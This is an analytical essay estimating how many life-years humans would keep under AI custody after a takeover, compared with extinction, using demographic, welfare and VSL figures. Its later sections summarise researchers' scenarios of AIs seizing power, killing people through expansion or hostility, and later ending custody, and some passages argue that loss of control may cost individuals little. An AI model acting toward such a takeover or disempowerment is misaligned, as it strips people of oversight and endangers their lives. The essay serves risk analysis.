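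At 2026 death rates, about 6.8 billion of the people alive today will still be alive in 2046, with an average of 32 years left each, or 220 billion life-years in total. By 2076 only 3.6 billion will be alive, all of them 50 or older, with an average of 17 years left each. That leaves about 63 billion life-years, a sixth of the present total. People will have lived most of the other five-sixths before the takeover, so those years will not have been lost.

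Each year that passes without a takeover, the presentist total falls by one life-year for each of today's people still alive. It falls by about 8.3 billion life-years in the first year and by about 6.8 billion in the year after 2046. Lewis notes that presentism therefore implies a fairly short time horizon, and that on this view money spent to prevent an extinction in ten years' time buys less than the same money spent against an equal risk today.

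Necessitarians who choose at the time of the takeover count everyone alive at that time. The world will have more than 9 billion people by 2037 and 10 billion by about 2058, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The demographic summary *World* puts the peak at 10.29 billion in 2084. Interpolating between the UN's figures gives about 9.5 billion in 2046 and a little over 10.2 billion in 2076.

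Everyone aged 20 or over in 2046 is already alive today, so their 220 billion life-years carry over from the presentist sum. In the UN projections reproduced in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, the number of people under 20 barely changes, from 2.64 billion in 2030 to 2.61 billion in 2050. At nearly 67 years each, these young people would add 174 billion life-years, for a total of 394 billion.

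Applying the same method to 2076 requires the numbers of people under 25 and between 25 and 49. Interpolating between the UN's figures for 2050 and 2100 gives the number under 25. People between 25 and 49 will be the survivors of the 3.25 billion who are under 25 in 2050. Together the two groups would have about 325 billion years left, and people alive today who survive to 2076 would bring the total to 388 billion.

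| Year of takeover | Presentism, choosing today: people | Presentism, choosing today: life-years | Necessitarianism, choosing at the takeover: people | Necessitarianism, choosing at the takeover: life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | 372 billion | 8.3 billion | 372 billion |
| 2046 | 6.8 billion | 220 billion | 9.4 billion | 394 billion |
| 2076 | 3.6 billion | 63 billion | 9.8 billion | 388 billion |

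The populations in the right-hand part of the table are slightly smaller than the UN's because they are calculated with death rates fixed at their 2026 level. With the UN's falling rates, the life-year totals for later dates would be larger in both parts. In 2046, for example, each extra year of remaining life expectancy would add more than 9 billion life-years to the necessitarian total.

The necessitarian total stays nearly the same because ageing offsets population growth. At constant death rates, the average person would have about 42 years of life left in 2046 and 40 in 2076, compared with 44.8 now. Lewis expected this effect and thought it would lower the value of preventing a later extinction somewhat, but not dramatically.

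By 2076 the necessitarian total is six times the presentist one. If a presentist and a necessitarian both chose in 2076, their totals would be the same. If a strict necessitarian chose today between policies that change who is born, their total would be close to the presentist's 63 billion years of life.

### Comparison with ordinary deaths

According to Statistics Times, about 63.6 million people will die in 2026, close to Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Extinction would kill as many people as die in 130 years at that rate.

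The difference is larger in life-years than in deaths, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old. If each person who dies loses the years that survivors of the same age can expect, the UN's death rates by age imply a loss of about 1.37 billion life-years in 2026, or 22 per death. Nearly a fifth of that loss comes from the 3.4 million babies who die before their first birthday. Someone killed in an extinction would lose 44.8 years on average, about twice the average for an ordinary death.

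Extinction in 2026 would take as many life-years from people now alive as about 270 years of ordinary deaths. For a presentist choosing today, a takeover in 2076 threatens as many life-years as about 46 years of such deaths.

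## What a remaining year is worth

The 372 billion years that people have left include years of depression and back pain as well as good health, and a plain count weights them all equally. Health economists give more weight to healthy years, happiness researchers count points of life satisfaction, and government agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. All of these methods assume that death is bad for people because it takes away good years they would otherwise have had.

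### Years adjusted for health

If h is the average weight of everyone's remaining years, on a scale where 1 is full health, the world total is N × R × h.

The Global Burden of Disease study provides an estimate of h. *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap* (Hay, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports that healthy life expectancy worldwide in 2023 was 10.7 years shorter than life expectancy, a difference of 14.5 per cent of the average life. That makes h about 0.855 and reduces 372 billion life-years to 318 billion. The paper's uncertainty range for the difference, 8.2 to 13.7 years, gives totals between 303 and 331 billion.

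These figures cover whole lives from birth, but most people now alive have already lived some of their healthiest years. At the other extreme, if everyone still had the full 10.7 years of lost health ahead of them, the total would be 283 billion. The true figure probably lies between 283 and 318 billion.

Much of the loss comes from conditions that rarely kill, such as low back pain, depression, anxiety and hearing loss. People in high-income countries lose 12.7 years of healthy time, more than the average, largely because they live longer. According to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), healthy life expectancy worldwide is still slightly below its 2019 level. None of this changes the total much. As Lewis points out, the total would halve only if everyone lived at a weight of about 0.5, close to the weights health economists use for major depression or blindness.

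### Points of life satisfaction

Health weights largely leave out loneliness, poverty and dull work. Surveys of life satisfaction cover these by asking people to rate their lives as a whole, often from 0 to 10. To turn ratings into a measure of value, one subtracts the neutral level, which is the rating at which being alive is no better for a person than being dead. The world total is then

N × R × (average satisfaction − neutral level)

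The unit is one point of satisfaction for one person for one year. Economists call it a WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year.

The rating scale does not determine the neutral level. The midpoint, 5, is a natural choice if people below it are more dissatisfied than satisfied. But many people who rate their lives at 3 or 4 presumably want to go on living, which suggests a lower level, such as 2. The table shows the totals if we assume, for illustration, an average rating of 5.5 at every age.

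| Neutral level | Average points above neutral | World total (billion WELLBYs) | Total if everyone's rating fell by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 2,046 | 1,674 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1,302 | 930 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 186 | −186 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −186 | −558 |

Raising the neutral level from 2 to 5 removes six-sevenths of the total. It also makes a given loss of satisfaction matter proportionally more. If loss of control lowered everyone's rating by one point, life under custody would keep 71 per cent of the value of ordinary life with the neutral level at 2, but would be worse than extinction with the neutral level at 5.

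### Whether the average year is good

In the last row of the table, the average life is already worse than being dead, even before a takeover. A commenter on Lewis's post grants that many fairly wealthy Europeans and Americans may have very good years but considers it highly questionable that the average person's years are good at all. If the average person's years are bad, extinction benefits the people it kills, as a group, and custody harms them by prolonging their lives.

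Lewis replied with results from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. In the 2014 wave, Egypt was the only country where fewer than half of respondents called themselves happy or very happy. Happiness was only weakly linked to wealth, since more than 80 per cent of respondents in Zimbabwe chose one of those answers, compared with only 55 per cent in Bulgaria. Lewis acknowledged that many poorer countries had no data. Lewis also argued that nobody hesitates to rescue a child drowning in a pond out of doubt that a longer life would be good for the child.

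The commenter answered that people may have evolved to overestimate the value of their own lives, a bias known as the Pollyanna principle. If so, the evidence from behaviour is weaker too, because people with a strong evolved fear of death would avoid danger however badly their lives were going. But the commenter did not estimate the size of the bias, which would have to be very large for most people who call themselves happy to have lives worse than death. And if a good life consists partly in getting what one wants, a strong desire to go on living is some reason to think that living on is good for a person.

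Lewis's survey evidence makes a positive total likely, but it doesn't settle the neutral level or show whether the total is closer to 186 billion points or 1,302 billion. "Happy" is not a point on a scale that includes being dead, and even if most people are happy, the suffering of a minority could bring down the average.

### The price of a small risk

Government agencies value safety measures by finding out what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is that payment divided by the reduction in risk. If people will each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, the VSL is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to measure such payments. Researchers can ask people directly or observe what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they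 accept for dangerous work.

The world total is the number of people alive times the value of a statistical life (VSL). At $10 million each, roughly the figure US agencies use, 8.3 billion lives are worth $83 quadrillion. But most people could not pay as much for safety as Americans do. European income per head is about half the American level, and *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) notes that estimates of the European VSL are also about half as large. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) calculates that $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If the same ratio held everywhere, the lives of everyone now living would be worth 180 years of world consumption. At an assumed $10,000 of annual consumption per head, that is about $15 quadrillion.

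The gap between $15 quadrillion and $83 quadrillion reflects how much money people have. It isn't evidence that a year means less to someone in a poor country. Money totals are therefore a poor way to compare welfare across countries, though they help one country decide what it should spend. Official prices may also be too low. Viscusi (2018), in *International Guideposts for Pricing Lives*, argues that governments and companies worldwide tend to undervalue risks to life.

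A VSL is also reliable only for small risks. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that it is a local measure, and that people would pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death. But they can't pay more than they have, as *Risk-Aversion Sets Life Value* points out, and few have $10 million. The world total makes most sense when multiplied by a small change in probability. At American prices, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $8.3 trillion.

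### Posner's discount for tiny risks

The American judge Richard Posner applied this kind of reasoning to extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He thought that as risks become very small, the amount people will pay to avoid them falls faster than the risks themselves, and that people might demand no compensation at all for the tiniest risks. He therefore valued each life less when the risk was tiny. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of attempts to stop a particle collider in court, objects that a life is worth the same however likely it is to end. It multiplies a standard $5 million per life by the world's population at the time, about six billion, to get $30 quadrillion.

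Someone adding up expected welfare should side with *The Black Hole Case*, though Posner may be right about how people behave, because a person who dies loses the same years whether the chance of death was one in ten or one in a billion. The article then adds the lives of future people for as long as the Earth lasts, valuing each year of life at $129,000. A presentist would count only the years left to people now alive. At $129,000 each, those 372 billion life-years are worth $48 quadrillion.

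### What governments should spend

Shulman and Thornley use the VSL to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They calculate from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together carry about a 1.85 per cent risk of such a catastrophe over the next decade. An American's risk of dying in one is then about 1 per cent, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

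"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and, it assumes, lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. If the value of a statistical life is $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years lowers this to $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved belong to Americans already alive, so their share is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

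Shulman and Thornley chose these inputs to be cautious. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that figure, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. With the cautious inputs and each quality-adjusted life year valued at $100,000 instead, the benefits are $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. The weakest part of the case is the assumed reduction in risk, for which they offer little direct evidence.

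Jones considers only AI and, in the main calculation, also gives future generations no weight. To someone whose life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the average annual income in the United States. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. They face a 1 per cent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of that removable part.

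With those assumptions, it is best to spend 15.8 per cent of national income on safety every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If a life is worth only $5 million, the share falls to 8.3 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk, the value of a life and the effectiveness of spending. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Adding one future generation of the same size as the present one, with lives worth twice as much, raises the main estimate from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

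Some results for other populations and risks are of similar size. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society should give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid even a 1 per cent risk of AI doom, but it counts welfare over an endless future. Martin and Pindyck's *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* also arrives at 10 per cent or more, to avoid major pandemics.

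Chevalier replies to Jones that actual spending on extinction risks implies a much lower value per life. The United States has spent perhaps $3 billion on defence against asteroids. Chevalier roughly estimates that this halved the yearly risk of an impact that would devastate the country, from 2.4 in a million to 1.2 in a million. Over ten years that saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation, at around $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value Jones uses. Yet only 9 per cent of Americans in a 2023 poll thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that the public may not understand very small probabilities, and that countries may leave the spending to other countries.

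Chevalier also notes that Jones has to treat extinction as no worse than the sum of individual deaths. That assumption fits presentism and necessitarianism, but not totalism.

These valuations compare catastrophe with ordinary life, so they overstate the benefit of replacing extinction with custody. The three invented people kept 54 per cent of their expected welfare in custody. If the same share applies, an American who would pay $100,000 to eliminate a 1 per cent risk of extinction should pay about $54,000 to replace it with a 1 per cent risk of custody.

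### Discounting

Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones, partly because money invested now will grow. That reason doesn't apply to years of life. Bostrom considers only pure time preference, the tendency to care less about something because it comes later, and models the chance of dying before then separately.

If a person has the same chance of dying every year, m, their remaining life expectancy is 1/m. Discounting future years at a rate of r reduces the present value of that expectancy to 1/(m + r). If m is 2.5 per cent, the person can expect 40 more years, which a discount rate of 3 per cent reduces to 1/0.055, or about 18. A discount rate of 1.5 per cent reduces them to 25, and a rate of 7 per cent to between 10 and 11.

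Real death rates rise with age, so fewer of people's remaining years lie in the very distant future, and discounting takes away less. For someone certain to live exactly 40 more years, discounting at 3 per cent leaves a total of 23 years. If everyone in each broad age group lived exactly the group's average remaining time, discounting at that rate would reduce the world total from 372 billion years to about 190 billion. The share held by people under 20 would fall from 48 to 40 per cent, because more of their years are far away.

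Discounting also gives more weight to the early years of custody. In the earlier example of 6 years of upheaval followed by 30 settled years, a 3 per cent rate lowers the average quality weight from 0.8 to 0.75.

Presentism and necessitarianism don't require discounting, since someone alive today exists just as much at 80 as at 20. A presentist who discounts needs a separate reason to care less about that person's old age.

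### Diminishing value of extra years

Even without discounting, each additional year of life may be worth less than the one before. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them immediately on tails, although their expected years would stay the same. To represent this preference, he uses a standard formula from economics in which the value of Y years is proportional to Y raised to the power 1 − γ. The number γ measures how quickly additional years lose value, and Bostrom takes 0.26 as typical of studies in health economics.

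With γ at 0.26, doubling a person's years multiplies their value by 1.67, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of winning is at least 60 per cent. Bostrom's imagined life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 ordinary spans of 40 years, instead of 35. The effect is modest for ordinary lifespans, where 36 years have 92.5 per cent of the value of 40, instead of 90 per cent.

How this affects different generations depends on which years the formula counts. If every year counts equally, the 68 years left to the hypothetical ten-year-old are worth 5.7 times the 12 left to the 75-year-old. If value diminishes with remaining years, the ratio falls to 3.6, because the child's later years count for less. If it diminishes with total lifespan, including the years already lived, the ratio rises to 6.9, because the 75-year-old has had most of a long life. The coin flip concerns remaining years,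 but people who think a child's death is worse because the child has had so little life are thinking of total lifespan.

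## How many people would be spared, and for how long

A takeover that stops short of extinction could still kill billions, so eight billion is the upper limit on the number of people spared. Nobody can measure in advance what share would be spared, so the available figures rest on guesses about how AI systems might seize power and what they would then want. The figures differ mainly because people disagree about whether such systems would care about humans even slightly.

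### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed estimate, which Redwood Research published in September 2025. He calls it low-effort and very speculative. It divides the deaths among three causes.

Some people die in the takeover itself. Killing many people may help AIs win or keep power, especially if they are too weak to be sure of winning otherwise. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs along the way could kill many more. But AIs might spare people because they need human allies for a while. Leaving aside cases where industrial expansion kills everyone, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover kills 25 per cent of people on average and has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

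The largest cause of death is industrial expansion after the takeover. AIs that build as fast as they can would destroy the conditions humans need to live, for example by boiling the oceans. Keeping people alive through this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very slight wish to keep humans alive could be enough. The AIs might have such a wish themselves, or others, such as aliens they meet later, might offer them something in exchange for keeping humans alive.

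Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight motivation at 85 per cent. He sees about a 20 per cent chance that it would not be enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another, or never get round to something that matters so little to them. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70 per cent chance that a slight motivation exists and saves people. Greenblatt raises the chance of survival a little because some AIs might care much more, and others might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. On average, expansion kills about 30 per cent.

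The third cause is active hostility. Humans feature heavily in the data that AIs learn from, so AIs might develop specific preferences about what happens to humans. Greenblatt gives this an 8 per cent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction. These figures include cases where AIs rewire people's minds without consent, which Greenblatt counts as death.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, and Greenblatt's overall figure is about 25. In the other 75 per cent of takeovers, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. He doesn't show how he got the 35 per cent, but his other numbers support it. When they don't kill everyone, expansion kills about 16 per cent of people on average and the takeover itself kills about 21 per cent. If these causes are independent, 66 per cent of people survive both, and hostility lowers that by two or three points.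 Expected deaths over all takeovers are then 25 per cent plus three-quarters of 35 per cent, or about half of everyone alive.

### Whether AIs would care at all

The estimate depends most on the 85 per cent chance that AIs would care about humans at least a little. A commenter on Greenblatt's post accepts the structure of the argument but puts that chance at 10 to 15 per cent at most, because developers who could make an AI care about humans in a way that survives superintelligence would probably have prevented the takeover too. With the commenter's figure, the chance that a slight motivation saves people falls from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent, and expected deaths rise to 90 per cent or more.

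Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, explains why AIs that didn't care about people at all would kill them. The biosphere contains energy that an AI could use, and people would freeze if it enclosed the sun to collect sunlight. Humans who had built one superintelligence might also build a second, which could threaten the first. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them all closely enough to prevent this. A commenter on the post replies that several superintelligent AI police for every human would still use far less than a trillionth of the AIs' resources. That weakens the security argument for killing people, but only if the AIs have some reason to devote even that much to guarding them.

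The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, also commenting on Soares's post, argues that they probably would. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people already spend far more than that on protecting nature, on animals and on gods they doubt exist. Christiano sees many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it, and doesn't think anyone can be confident that it wouldn't. He still puts the chance of billions of deaths at around 50 per cent. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between powerful AIs, where being a few days faster could decide who wins, though it would hardly matter to AIs without rivals.

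Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argue that slight caring would rarely take a form that helps people, on a page of the book's online supplement titled *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove its parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit people to suit its other preferences. An AI might also grant wishes without safeguards until someone wished for everyone's destruction, or value all life forms about equally and build a paradise for nematodes. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as examples rather than predictions, and think even a small enclosure of happy humans is unlikely. Another page, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though it gives no number and disclaims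 complete certainty.

This is a stronger objection to Greenblatt's estimate than the claim that AIs would be indifferent. His 85 per cent is the chance that AIs would have some motivation to keep humans alive, but people whom an AI had edited beyond recognition would count as dead under his definition. He allows for this only within his small figure for hostility. However, most of the examples in the supplement show that slight caring could produce a bad or strange world rather than early deaths. People living under the fixed values of the 2020s, or in a world that granted their spiteful wishes, might still have many years left. Such worlds affect the quality of life in custody more than the number of people spared.

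### Whether half could die

Some forecasters think a takeover would probably kill either few people or nearly everyone. If the oceans began to boil, humans would fight back, and AIs that would otherwise have tolerated them might exterminate them as a threat. Defences also tend to hold until they fail completely. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. Most aircraft accidents likewise kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

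One such forecast gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive remnant, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. The expected death toll given takeover is about 89 per cent. That figure follows if takeover happens only in the first two cases and the second kills half of all people on average, because 29 plus half of 8 is 33, and 33 divided by 37 (29 plus 8) is 0.89. This leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody. If they made up a tenth of the 63 per cent, the expected death toll given takeover would fall to 76 per cent.

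The comparison with aircraft is weak, because passengers share one cabin and one impact, while people are spread over a planet. Continent-wide disasters can kill many people and leave many alive, as the Black Death did in Europe. The point about resistance is stronger, but it applies mainly to AIs that humans could still hurt. AIs with overwhelming power could move people into shelters before the climate changed, and would have little to fear from those who objected.

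### Estimates from 2026

In recent public statements, AI researchers seldom say how many people would survive a takeover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expects humans to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happens.

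Hubinger's figure is the overall chance of extinction, so we can infer little from it about how often a takeover would spare people unless we also estimate the chance of takeover. Suppose extinction has a 10 per cent chance and comes only through takeover. If takeover has a 40 per cent chance, a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, which is Greenblatt's figure. If takeover has a 12 per cent chance, five-sixths end in extinction.

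Estimates of "doom" are even harder to use, because people define the word differently. About 80 per cent of the 21 people who answered a question in *quick polls on agi doom*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, did not count disempowerment as doom, so they would not count a takeover that spared everyone.

### From deaths to life-years

Greenblatt's numbers imply that an average of 49 per cent of people survive across all takeovers, including those that end in extinction. Among only the takeovers that end in custody, the average is 65 per cent.

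The comparison between custody and extinction uses the second average, which covers only takeovers that leave survivors. If 65 per cent of people survive, 5.4 billion are spared and 2.9 billion are killed. With ordinary lifespans afterwards, the survivors have 242 billion life-years left, about two-thirds of the 372 billion left to everyone alive today. The first average, used to judge a takeover whose outcome is still unknown, gives 181 billion life-years because a quarter of takeovers leave no survivors.

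A forecaster can be very pessimistic about takeover and still think that custody would save many people. If every takeover killed either everyone or almost no one, custody would preserve nearly all 372 billion life-years, however rare it was. The forecast of 89 per cent deaths implies an average of 41 billion life-years preserved across all takeovers. The average for custody alone depends on how often the AIs keep a tiny remnant of humanity alive. If they never do, custody spares half of all people and preserves 186 billion life-years. If they do so in half of the worst cases, custody is more common but spares only 18 per cent of people on average and preserves 66 billion life-years.

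These totals assume that deaths fall evenly across ages. The survivors would have about 305 billion life-years left if a takeover killed the oldest 35 per cent of people, and about 180 billion if it killed the youngest 35 per cent. A breakdown of hospitals and food supplies would kill many old people and many infants, so the true figure could be above or below 242 billion.

### Shorter, ordinary and much longer lives

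The people a takeover spares might live shorter lives than they would have under human control. AIs could let medicine decline or move people into crowded shelters. If everyone's yearly risk of dying doubled, each adult would face roughly the risk of someone eight years older, because adult death rates double with about every eight years of age. Average remaining life would fall from 44.8 years to 38. With 65 per cent of people spared, the total would fall from 242 to 205 billion life-years. That loss of about 37 billion is smaller than the 130 billion lost to deaths in the takeover.

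For people to live ordinary lifespans, AIs would have to maintain today's food supply and health care, or let humans do so. In an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt didn't count people as killed if AIs let them live a normal lifespan but withheld immortality. In that comment he first put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, and later lowered it to perhaps 20 per cent.

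AIs that had taken over the world might also develop much better medicine and share it. Bostrom gets his figure of 1,400 years from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent a year. If everyone's yearly risk stayed at 0.07 per cent, life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,430 years, which Bostrom rounds to 1,400. Risks of 0.05 and 0.08 per cent would give 2,000 and 1,250 years. Lifespans would vary greatly around these averages. If the average were 1,400 years, a tenth of people would die within about 150 years and half within about 970.

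Bostrom considers the figure conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, and superintelligence could prevent many of those too. He also mentions mind uploading (running a copy of someone's mind on a computer) and says regular backups could make lives vastly longer.

Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is for a superintelligence that humans launch successfully. If the 5.4 billion survivors under custody also lived that long, they would have 7.6 trillion life-years in total, about 20 times what all 8.3 billion people have left at today's death rates. Custody could then give existing people more years than human control without the medicine needed for such long lives. Human control with the same medicine would give them even more, because nobody would have died in a takeover.

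A smaller medical advance would also make a large difference. Bostrom considers a case in which ageing remains untreated but life expectancy rises by 20 years. Adding those years to the 44.8 would give the survivors 350 billion life-years in total, nearly as many as everyone has now.

If keeping people alive already takes so few of the AIs' resources, they could probably afford to extend lives too. It is less clear that they would want to. An AI that cared about each person might well cure ageing. One that kept humans as a record of its origins, or because aliens paid for the species to survive, could replace each generation with the next and have no reason to keep any individual alive for centuries. On presentist and necessitarian views, custody by an AI that cared about each person would be far more valuable.

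Even a small chance of very long lives greatly raises the average. If custody has a 5 per cent chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise brings ordinary ones, the expected remaining life rises from 44.8 years to 113, or 2.5 times as much. If extra years lose value at the rate Bostrom takes from health economics, the same chance multiplies the value of life in custody by 1.6. Discounting future years at 3 per cent weakens the effect much further. An average that includes the 1,400-year case therefore depends mostly on how someone values a small chance of a very long life, so it is safer to keep that case separate.

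### Custody that might end

People in custody cannot make their custodian keep them alive. AIs that spare humans because they need allies might stop needing them. A later generation of AIs might have different aims, or the AIs might come to see humans as a threat. When humans are in control, they can at least try to remove a dangerous government or change a dangerous policy. People in custody lose that ability, and the resulting risk of early death is a disadvantage of losing control even if daily life is otherwise comfortable.

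If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the custodian kills everyone, custody has a 64 per cent chance of lasting 45 years. If we also assume that each person's ordinary risk of dying is the same every year, a life expectancy of 44.8 years corresponds to a yearly risk of 1/44.8, or 2.23 per cent. The extra 1 per cent raises this to 3.23 per cent, and life expectancy falls to 1 ÷ 0.0323, or about 31 years.

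The longer people could otherwise live, the more a given risk costs them:

| Yearly chance that custody ends | Average years, ordinary lifespans | Average years, 1,400-year lifespans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 43 | 583 |
| 1% | 31 | 93 |
| 5% | 14 | 20 |

If the risk that the custodian kills the people in its care is 1 per cent a year, its medicine adds about 62 years to the average life instead of 1,355. At 5 per cent, it adds six. People gain little from medicine that prevents ageing if their custodian will probably kill them within a few decades.

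Real death rates rise with age, so many people would die of old age before the custodian acted, and the loss for ordinary lifespans is smaller than the table suggests. If everyone would otherwise live exactly the average remaining time for their broad age group, a 1 per cent yearly risk lowers the overall average to 35 years. People under 20 lose 18 of their 67 remaining years, while those aged 60 to 79 lose just over one of their 16. With 65 per cent of people spared, the total is about 189 billion life-years instead of 242 billion.

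The risk might also fall with time. AIs would have the strongest reasons to kill people while their own power was insecure, and a custodian that had kept people alive for decades would have shown that it was at least willing to do so. If the 1 per cent risk lasted only ten years and then vanished, the average would be 41 years, compared with 31 if the risk stayed constant. The risk could instead rise if the AIs kept creating successors whose aims drifted further from those of the original AIs.

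Human control has dangers too, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and today's life tables don't include the chance that one of these kills billions. A custodian might prevent such disasters. The danger of custody therefore counts against losing control only to the extent that it exceeds the danger of human control, and if custody were safer, the difference would count in favor of losing control. The comparison with extinction needs no such adjustment, because any risk that a custodian will kill people later reduces the years that custody gives them.

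## Whether loss of control makes a person's life worse

People in custody might have decades of life left but would have no say in how the world is run. On presentist and necessitarian views, that loss matters only to the extent that it makes life worse for someone who counts. Any such harm lowers the quality weight q.

### Losses to humanity and losses to people

Much of the concern about AI takeover is for humanity as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as an existential concern even if people remain numerous and prosperous. It rates human agency from 0 to 1, defining agency as people's practical ability, through their institutions, to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change how AI is governed.

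On both views, a fall in that score from 1 to 0 is not a loss in itself. When a small country merges with a larger neighbour, it loses its independence, but whether its citizens are worse off depends on how they live afterwards. The same is true if humanity loses control of its long-term future. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He counts humanity as largely disenfranchised in that case, but few people now alive would have a worse life because of decisions made around distant stars.

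*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way of ever regaining their influence. People now alive would be under AI custody for at most the rest of their lives, so custody that ended after 120 years would be as bad for nearly all of them as custody that never ended.

A presentist can still think that collective self-government matters for its own sake, or that seizing power is unjust whatever its effects. The formula for comparing custody with extinction doesn't include these values.

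### Personal freedom and a share in control

Losing a share in collective control doesn't always mean losing personal freedom. A foreign resident who can't vote may work, marry and travel as freely as citizens do. Prisoners in some countries can vote even though they are confined. Custody removes the vote, or at least any vote that matters, but it might or might not restrict people's work, family life, movement and personal projects.

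Bales distinguishes two kinds of power that help explain the difference. One is power over other people, which becomes domination when it is illegitimate. The other is power to do things, meaning the capacity to take a broad range of actions. Power over people doesn't always harm them. In an example Bales takes from the philosopher Amy Allen, a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and for their benefit.

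Power that consists in dominating others always comes at their expense, but power to do things need not. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while patients gain years of life. Bales points out that the usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power is about power to do things, since money and technology help with almost any goal. That argument therefore doesn't show that humans lose whatever AIs gain.

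After a takeover, AI systems could control people, but how far they would interfere with daily life depends partly on their goals. AIs with modest goals would need few resources and little from people. AIs whose goals had no upper limit might try to extract as much work from people as possible and suppress even minor interference. Bales thinks AIs would have most reason to control people directly if they were strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to benefit from human labour or fear human resistance. Even then, trading with people might take less effort than forcing them. Much stronger AIs would have little reason to direct anyone, although they might still take the resources people need.

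Some of the power people lose in custody is power over others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that controlling oneself is usually good but controlling other people is not. Personal freedom is mostly control over oneself. Collective control also lets some people direct others, sometimes cruelly, and the people being directed may lose little when that control ends.

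### Whether most people have any control to lose

Some writers on AI argue that a typical person already has almost no control over how the world is run. This person does a job that someone else would do in much the same way, buys goods at prices they can't affect, and almost never casts a deciding vote in an election. They can lose their job in a recession without warning, and scientists they have never met decide what to invent. Even presidents and billionaires influence only a few areas and are nearly as helpless as everyone else in the rest.

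Most people seem reasonably happy. They find meaning in family, friends, work and hobbies, none of which requires influence over civilisation. The argument goes that if AI systems replaced the officials, bankers and engineers who now make the important decisions, a typical person might hardly notice, and might even benefit from better medicine and more competent government. European aristocrats lost most of their power during industrialisation, but their descendants live more comfortably than they did.

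This argument is about a gradual shift of power to many AI systems that still respect property rights. Its supporters are less hopeful about a single dominant AI, which would have no reason to leave people anything unless it cared about them. Custody assumes that the AIs have some reason to keep people alive, but not necessarily to keep them comfortable.

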